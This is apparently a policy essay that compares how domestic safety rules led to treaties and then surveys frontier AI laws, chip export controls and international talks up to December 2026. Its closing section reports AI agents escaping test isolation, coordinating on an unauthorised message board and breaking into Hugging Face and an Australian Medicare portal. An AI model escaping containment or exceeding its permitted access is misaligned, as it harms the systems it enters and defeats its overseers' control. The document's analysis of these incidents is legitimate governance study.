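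Governments that expect a treaty may adopt weaker domestic rules. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models governments that set policy now and negotiate later. A government that allows more coal plants will pollute more if the talks fail. This makes failure worse for the others, who will then concede more to avoid it. Every government has the same incentive, so emissions can end up higher than if nobody had planned to negotiate. The model has only two periods and leaves much out, but it is a reason to doubt that a conference date several years away will encourage governments to act early.

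### How domestic rules get in the way

Besides weakening a government's bargaining power, a domestic rule can hinder an agreement by fixing a definition of what is restricted. Companies invest based on that definition, courts interpret it and officials issue licences under it. A government that accepts a different definition in a treaty has to reopen an argument it has already settled at home. Belgium and Britain would have had to do this to accept a total ban on cloning. The United States insisted on double hulls when other governments accepted equivalent designs, which left tanker owners with two sets of rules.

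Domestic rules can also make a problem seem less urgent. Public interest in the ozone layer faded after the American aerosol ban, for example. Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter thought the fall in emissions would allow enough time for international talks. The fall did gain some time, but governments let several years pass before they negotiated seriously.

A third difficulty arises when two large markets adopt different rules, because companies in each market have already paid to comply with its version. A neutral limit, such as the one on total CFC production, can settle a dispute about methods, but it can't resolve a disagreement about values, such as the one over cloning.

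Negotiators and legislators can reduce some of these costs in advance. If a treaty measures cuts from a baseline year that precedes the first domestic rules, countries that acted early get credit for the cuts they have already made. A domestic law can let officials accept foreign standards that give equal protection, or require them to revise the law's definitions once a treaty exists. The American tanker law of 1972 partly did this.

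### Which conditions the cases support

The evidence is strongest for control of a market or a supply. In the ozone, tanker and missile cases, countries accepted burdensome rules when a state or a small group controlled something they wanted. The nuclear treaties and the laboratory guidelines spread without such leverage, but they required little of most countries that adopted them. Kyoto is the main exception. It set costly limits with no trade penalty for staying out, and the United States never joined. Leverage can fail when other countries have some of their own, as the EU found when it tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions.

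Agreement on what to limit also seems to matter. The cloning talks failed even though every government opposed reproductive cloning and would have given up almost nothing by banning it. But states do not need to agree at the start. The ozone negotiators changed the subject of their talks in 1986, and the missile negotiators spent eighteen months on space rockets. Both groups needed something they could divide or trade.

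The cases give less support to some other conditions. There were many tanker owners, so a treaty does not require a small number of producers if a few ports or insurers can check everyone. The missile regime had no obvious industry support and did not follow a disaster. Acting alone was worthwhile in several cases where the international result was weak or very late, as the model predicts when other countries' restraint adds little.

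Being able to observe compliance may matter more after an agreement than in reaching one, and a rule that is easy to evade may even be easier to agree on. Governments adopted the oil discharge limits more readily than the equipment rules for tankers, although the limits were much harder to enforce.

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of all these conditions. If each condition is treated as either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and the table contains seven. In the ozone case, there were few producers, substitutes were on the way, the largest American market could be threatened with closure, and DuPont expected to profit. Any one of these conditions might have been enough when combined with one or two of the others. The HFC case does little to separate them because it had nearly all the same advantages. A more useful case would be a danger with few producers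 but no affordable substitute, or one with a cheap remedy that no powerful country backed.

### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Famous successes can make a condition look important when it is merely common. Suppose that 80 of 100 domestic safety rules are cheap to follow and 20 are expensive, and that one in ten of each kind leads to a treaty. Cheap and expensive rules are then equally likely to succeed, but eight of the ten treaties come from cheap rules. Someone who studied only those treaties might conclude that low cost explained the success.

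Including failures helps, but the ones included here, cloning and climate, are famous. The cases still leave out national rules that nobody tried to extend to other countries. Some of those might have spread so easily that no treaty was needed, as German water standards did when Hungary copied them.

The United States also went first in five of the seven cases. That leaves few others for comparison, so it is hard to tell from this list how much American power contributed. Finland's carbon tax may have had so little influence abroad because carbon dioxide is hard to limit, or because Finland is small.

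Hindsight also affects the judgements. CFCs look cheap to replace partly because the treaty created a market for substitutes, and Sunstein notes that the cost turned out lower than the EPA had expected. A foam manufacturer in 1980 would not have called compliance cheap. The low cost of replacing CFCs cannot fully explain why governments agreed to the treaty, because the treaty helped to lower that cost.

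Even the number of cases depends partly on how they are grouped. Nuclear liability law went from an American statute to a European treaty in three years, while reactor safety took forty, but the table puts both in one column. Separating them would add a quick success that did not need an accident to prompt it. Separating HFCs from carbon dioxide would turn one disappointing climate case into a success and a failure.

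DeSombre's book avoids part of this problem because it starts with domestic rules and examines which ones the United States tried to spread. Holzinger and her colleagues avoid another part by following the same 40 measures in every country they study. But DeSombre's evidence comes from one unusually powerful country. The Holzinger study covers only industrialised countries, and it measures how similar their policies became without showing which country's rule led to a treaty. A better test would list the domestic safety rules of several countries, large and small, before looking at what happened to any of those rules.

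## Frontier AI laws and international talks at the end of 2026

Domestic rules on frontier AI can still be recorded before anyone knows what will follow them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on companies that build the most capable models, the European Union has begun to enforce its own law, and China regulates AI services through a series of narrower rules. The American federal government has no comparable law, although it restricts exports of AI chips.

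Which models the American and European laws cover depends partly on the computing power used in training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ means a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, most capable models | China, generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | August 2023 |
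| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵, or designated by the Commission | None based on computing power |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Any company that provides such a model in the EU | Companies that offer services to the public in China |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | Same, but report within 72 hours and file ownership details | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models, report incidents | Control content, and register influential services after a security assessment |
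| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### What the American states require

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

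California's law (text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page) requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects. These include how the developer will secure unreleased models against theft, when it will use outside evaluators, and how it will manage the risks of using its models internally. It must also define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

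Each company, rather than the state, sets those thresholds. It decides which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do about them, and the law penalises it for breaking its own framework. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, while a rival promises only to add filters. Only the rival could lawfully release such a model, but the first company could change its framework as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

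This is still more than companies owed the public before. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough. A developer may not make misleading statements about its compliance or retaliate against safety staff who report violations, so a secret breach is riskier than it was. But the penalties are small, since even for a company that only just qualifies as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

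The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the final text has no such ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership and contact details rather than safety.

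The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and with its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it.

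California's law was clearly the template. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls it a model for the Illinois act. The shared definitions, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, are hard to explain otherwise.

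Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three states' laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. The second view seems more accurate for now. A company that reports incidents to all three states within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline, and one framework can probably satisfy all three laws.

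The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be a bigger problem. In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power.

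Under the state laws, a company that has trained even one model above the computing-power threshold is a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to models above the threshold. California encourages developers to report incidents with models below it but does not require them to. Crowell & Moring cited a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027. That projection may be too high if other companies have also learned to train strong models with less computing power. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

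### Europe's powers over individual models

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and a model above it is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the European Commission can also designate a model as posing this risk on other grounds, including after a warning from its scientific panel. A very capable model trained with little computing power could therefore still come under the strictest rules.

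Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Companies can rely on a code of practice to show compliance. The code leaves companies to define which risks are acceptable, much as the American state laws do.

The main difference is that European officials can examine a particular model and demand changes. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they can request access to a model, require a company to reduce its risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. They gained these powers on 2 August 2026. The possible fines are also much larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

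The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with providers since 2025. This is a sensible start, but it makes the law's effect hard for outsiders to judge. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

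### China's narrower rules

China has no unified national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that the government plans to speed up work on one. So far the government has regulated one kind of service at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. Rules took effect for recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic media and generative AI in 2023, labelling of AI-generated content in 2025 and ethics reviews in April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

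The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They require providers to keep out prohibited content, including content that threatens the political system, and to protect personal data. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures are stricter than the American state laws in limiting what a chatbot may say. But they exempt research and development if the company has not offered the result to the public, so they do much less than those laws about the risks of building a powerful model or using it internally.

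Chinese officials enforce the rules on content. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports penalties for apps that broke the labelling rules, including Jianying and Jimeng AI. A separate amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the worst security failures at critical infrastructure operators from 1 million to 10 million yuan, about $1.43 million, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

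China may soon address the risks of frontier development more directly. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, describes planned standards that would cover AI systems from development onwards and deal with the possibility that they escape human control. The reports gave no timetable, and the standards' legal force is unclear.

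### The dispute over a federal law

In the United States, people who want a federal law disagree about whether it should add to the state laws or replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

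An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

Several bills would create a federal standard. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of the most advanced systems take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. All bills that have not passed, including this one, will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

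Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, under the draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

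The state laws already allow for a federal law. Officials in California and New York can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's rule if the federal one is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires comparable independent audits. None of the three laws lets officials accept an international standard in the same way, but developers must describe how they take such standards into account.

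Trump's position changed several times in autumn 2026. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In October he announced a task force on superintelligence, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early November he did not mind "guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". A light federal law that overrides state laws would fit most of these statements, but a treaty with strict limits would not.

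### Export controls on AI chips

The federal government does restrict who can buy the hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, adopted their own controls on that equipment in 2023. Each government acted through its own law, as members of the missile regime do, but the three had no published common guidelines.

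In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. It would have limited chip sales to most of the world and required licences to export some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later used. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, two days before companies had to comply.

The United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China in 2025, then loosened them. In April the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In August it agreed to allow them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review.

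EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that China has proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that need government oversight before export. The proposal would distinguish transferring the technology from letting foreigners use a digital service, so some services based on large models would remain outside the controls.

### One treaty and many meetings

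The Council of Europe's convention is the first treaty devoted to AI. It requires members to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce risks to them. The duties apply to public authorities and companies acting for them. Each member can either apply the treaty's terms to other companies or take other suitable measures. National security is exempt.

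The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but signing alone does not bind it to these duties. The EU's ratification in May 2026 added little to what EU companies must do because the AI Act was already stricter.

At the UN, governments created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The panel published a preliminary report there that stressed the need for guardrails. The UN secretary-general also announced a child safety pledge, a fund and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. None of these limits frontier development. The United States, which has the strongest models, was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members, so the panel may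 struggle to influence it.

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks. In Seoul the next May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. California later required much the same by law. In this case a voluntary international commitment came before the domestic rule, though the summit was not the rule's only source, since some companies had published such policies before Seoul.

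Later summits paid less attention to safety. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a statement that China supported. The next summit, in India a year later, also ended with a non-binding declaration.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. These would be worldwide bans on uses and behaviours too dangerous to allow. Possible examples included letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human control. With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

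The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point, that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi said this in November 2024 but did not put it in a treaty. Talks in July 2026 exposed a dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

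### Proposals for something stronger

Koh and Walton based their September 2026 call for international legal action on technology executives' warnings about AI. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) had proposed a specific institution a year earlier. Its founding treaty would deal only with catastrophic risks and, unlike the Council of Europe's convention, would not mention human rights, because governments disagree about them. Members would set up oversight of the most advanced AI, basic safety requirements and a procedure for responding when an AI system misbehaves. Large technology companies would take part alongside governments.

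Bayer argues that an international body needs to control something its members cannot do without. Chips and data seem unsuitable, since companies can copy or steal technology and restrictions encourage illegal trade. Bayer instead proposes regulating the interfaces through which AI models connect to networks and other software. Companies would register powerful interfaces and accept basic standards, and members could cut off any company that broke them.

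This would work best for models that run on their developer's servers. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the developer's interface, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the frontier. Bayer also concedes that a superintelligent system with no such connection could still act through people.

Some developers want common limits as well. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company promise not to train models beyond certain limits until it could understand and monitor them well enough. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

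Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in response, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss does not depend on the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a model could become much more capable without crossing the limit. The proposal would also bind only the companies that chose to adopt it, but unlike the state laws, it would set the same stopping point for all of them.

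## Whether the conditions hold for frontier AI

Making limits like Pachocki's compulsory would take a law or a treaty, and people disagree about which should come first and whether a treaty is possible.

### Four views on who should act first

Sunstein thinks the United States can sensibly regulate AI alone, and that doing so may spur other countries to act. He sets three conditions for an American AI commission. It should protect against serious domestic risks, leave desirable innovation alone and not endanger American interests. A badly designed rule could make people less safe, for instance if a law against AI cyberattacks also slowed work on AI that defends against them.

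People who would wait for China reply that a rule on American companies alone would give up the country's lead, and the same harms would still arrive from elsewhere. Matt Reardon's comment on Sunstein's essay makes this view more persuasive by adding an assumption, held by many people in the AI debate, that whoever first passes a certain level of capability wins everything, with a small chance that the same conduct ruins everyone. On that assumption, a country that falls slightly behind might never recover, whereas a country that cuts its emissions alone loses a little each year. Reardon does not claim to know whether the assumption is true.

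*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that domestic regulation is necessary but not sufficient. People can use a model from any country with an internet connection, thieves can copy it, and competition pushes companies and governments to take risks. Regulating country by country would leave some places with weak rules and others with rules that conflict.

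In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht considers a meaningful preventive agreement nearly impossible because the United States needs little from other countries on AI, governments disagree about how important the technology is, and their views will change during years of negotiation. His model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. He would prepare for such moments by drafting short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt in a crisis, and by informing governments that might act as brokers, such as Switzerland and Qatar.

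Only the second of these views implies that a government should not act. The other three are compatible. Sunstein also wants an agreement with China, Trager and colleagues assume that the leading countries will regulate at home first, and Leicht's argument is not an objection to domestic law.

### What one country can achieve alone

A country can reduce some harms whatever happens abroad. It can punish a company that hides an incident, make developers protect their models from theft, and hold them responsible when their AI agents break into someone's network. Like nuclear licensing, such rules mainly protect people near the regulated activity.

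Other harms could come from any capable developer's model. Someone who wants help making a virus can download a foreign model, and could release the virus far from where it was designed. If American law required American models to refuse such requests, it would protect Americans only until a foreign model without the safeguard became capable enough to help. The best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier, so the protection would last some months.

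That time is valuable if governments use it, for instance to repair software or screen orders for synthetic DNA. But the benefit is much smaller than what the United States could gain by cutting CFCs on its own, which the EPA expected to prevent about a third of the projected ozone loss by 2050. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A law that delayed every American developer would achieve more, because most frontier models come from the United States.

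The condition that a country benefits from regulating alone therefore holds for rules on disclosure, security and domestic misuse. For limits on how capable models may become, it holds weakly for the United States and does not hold for countries without frontier developers.

### How much a country loses by going first

The American state laws place little burden on developers. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can publish a safety framework and report incidents without falling behind a Chinese rival, and the major developers already had frameworks. The objection about competition with China is much stronger against a rule that would make companies slow or stop development.

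A lead of a few months is easy to lose, but slower American progress might shrink it less than expected, because some Chinese companies distil American models and could slow down too. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A narrow lead is also a reason to want an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In the model, safety work can increase the risk by encouraging companies to deploy less mature systems sooner.

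If the United States and China each refuse to regulate frontier AI before the other does, neither will, and a rule that China must go first gives Beijing a veto over American safety law. The US Senate set a similar condition for climate limits in 1997, and developing countries did not meet it. China already regulates AI, although its rules cover content much more than frontier development.

The competitive loss from existing laws is therefore small, but the loss from a binding limit on development is unknown because no country has imposed one.

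### Which companies want their rivals bound

Anthropic supported California's law, and since June it has recommended a stricter threshold that would cover large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, instead of 10²⁶. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

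A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would probably not make that request, but a large developer can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made this kind of objection to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which also uses 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

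OpenAI has changed its position on regulation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI, but the company later opposed California's SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company asked the state in August 2026 to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It also asked that developers be required to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

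OpenAI made this request a month after its own agents had done that. The accident could therefore explain its change of mind better than any experience with the law. Other companies have resisted regulation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying weakened the California law before it passed.

DuPont had a clearer reason to want a treaty than AI developers do, because worldwide limits on CFCs would create a market for its substitutes. Limits on frontier AI would create no comparable market, though they might protect the leading companies from newcomers. Amodei has called for coordination to slow frontier development, but developers have mostly asked for American law or voluntary limits. The industry condition partly holds, because some leading companies want limits on their domestic rivals, but there is less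 evidence of a campaign for limits on foreign ones.

### Chips, markets and a certificate for countries

Trager and colleagues show how governments could turn control of markets and chips into pressure to regulate. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to license three groups:

- developers of models above a computing threshold, for which they suggest 10²⁴ operations as an example
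- companies that use more than a certain amount of computing power for training
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips.

The organisation would check each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and national regulators would deal with the companies. Governments could therefore join without showing their developers' secrets to foreign inspectors.

If a country lost its certificate for letting a company train a large model without a licence, certified countries would stop selling it advanced chips. They would also ban imports of its AI products and of any goods containing its AI, wherever they were made. In the stronger version of the scheme, a member that kept trading with the country would lose its own certificate, so each member would have a reason to enforce the ban without waiting for the others to organise a joint punishment.

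Aviation already works somewhat like this. The UN's civil aviation agency audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from countries whose supervision falls short. Ports apply similar pressure when they turn away badly equipped tankers.

The scheme would work best against a country that needed the members' markets and chips more than they needed its AI. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban American models on which much of their software depends. The United States could also retaliate, as it threatened to do over shipping emissions. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger version of the scheme could unravel if a few key markets left. They also concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers can stop a robot that contains an unlicensed model, but they can't stop someone from downloading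 the model.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together could put great pressure on other countries through chips and chipmaking machines. But the United States has moved from refusing China the H200 chip towards allowing sales in return for a share of the revenue, and it has not offered chips in return for safety rules. According to Leicht, it wants concessions from its allies on other matters and does not want anyone to regulate AI more.

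Leicht also wrote that the United States had no regulatory standard to export, which is no longer quite true. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. They expect many governments to want what the California law is meant to provide, such as reports when a model causes serious harm. The states have written a possible template, but the federal government, which controls trade and treaties, opposes robust regulation.

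The leverage condition is therefore only partly met, because those who control the supply of frontier AI have leverage but are unwilling to regulate. Europe is willing to regulate and has a large market, but other powers can push back, as they did when it tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions.

### What a computation threshold misses

A threshold based on training computation is practical because developers can estimate how much computation a model will need before training begins, and regulators can check the amount against the number of chips and the time they ran. Legislators can also easily copy the threshold from one law to another, as New York and Illinois did with California's 10²⁶ operations.

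Such copying can miss many models. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Constantin's account suggests that the law also had another gap, since its reporting rules did not cover models in internal testing. Both explanations may be right, and each supports the amendment wanted by the company it came from.

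Lowering the threshold would help temporarily. The table assumes that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that better methods reduce that number by a factor of either three or six each year. Both rates are illustrative.

| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
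| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A threshold of 10²⁵ would catch the capability for about two years in the first case and fifteen months in the second. Legislators could revise a state law in that time, but a treaty might not yet have entered into force.

Training thresholds also leave out the computing power used to run a model. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power. A model below the training threshold might therefore become dangerous if someone pays for long runs.

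The disclosure also worries people who want governments to verify a treaty by monitoring large data centres. In the discussion that backslashN started, one commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most of Anthropic's models, but not necessarily the strongest. If a top model originally took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and methods had since become three times as efficient, training it again would still take 10²⁶ operations. These figures are guesses, but the reply gives a fair reason not to dismiss computation as irrelevant.

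*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping a threshold current by having an expert panel lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less computation. The paper argues against using tests as the main trigger, because they cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of. The EU's law is closer to this design than the American laws are, because the Commission can both update the threshold and designate a model that falls below it.

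The procedure for changing the threshold is therefore a better template for a treaty than the threshold itself. The Montreal Protocol let its parties add chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and the drafters of the nuclear safety convention kept detailed technical standards out of the treaty because they would become outdated. If the threshold were lower, a revenue test like the one in the state laws could exempt startups, but it would work poorly in a treaty because a government laboratory may have no revenue.

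Inspectors could also look at how developers use their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, so that auditors can estimate what share of computing power goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to evade the audit.

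Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. It plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This is a useful trial, but the company can withdraw that access, and a government that doubts a foreign rival's promises would want more than a voluntary arrangement. The observability condition holds for large purchases of chips but not for training or internal use.

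### Agreement on what to prohibit

The proposed international red lines would ban certain uses and behaviours, whereas AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes American state laws that mainly require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers must explain how they would manage the risk of a model escaping their control, but the laws do not forbid building a model that could escape.

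European law comes closer, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic's draft federal bill would give the American government a narrower power. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's law already uses the same figures, but to define which risks a company must write about.

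Those figures would make a poor red line between countries. A regulator with access to a model might judge whether it could contribute to 50 deaths, but a foreign government could not easily check that judgement. A ban on letting AI order the use of nuclear weapons is simpler to state, and the American and Chinese presidents have already agreed on the principle, but such a ban would not restrict the training of frontier models.

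The cloning talks failed even though every government opposed reproductive cloning, because some insisted on a wider ban. AI negotiations could fail the same way if governments used talks on a narrow red line to settle disputes over distillation, chip exports or censorship. At present the condition holds for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not for limits on frontier development.

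### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

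The response was mostly domestic. OpenAI asked for amendments to California's law, and in November the state sued the company, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. In September, the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, but their call was not binding. The break-in may have influenced them, but the timing alone does not prove it.

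In an earlier breach, in June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay makes this breach look more like Chernobyl. The Soviet Union failed to warn other countries promptly in 1986, and governments responded with a treaty on notification. A similar treaty for AI would ask developers' home countries to pass on reports that some domestic laws already require.

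On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, and did not publish their methods or the names of the affected algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the move to newer standards. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research in this area.

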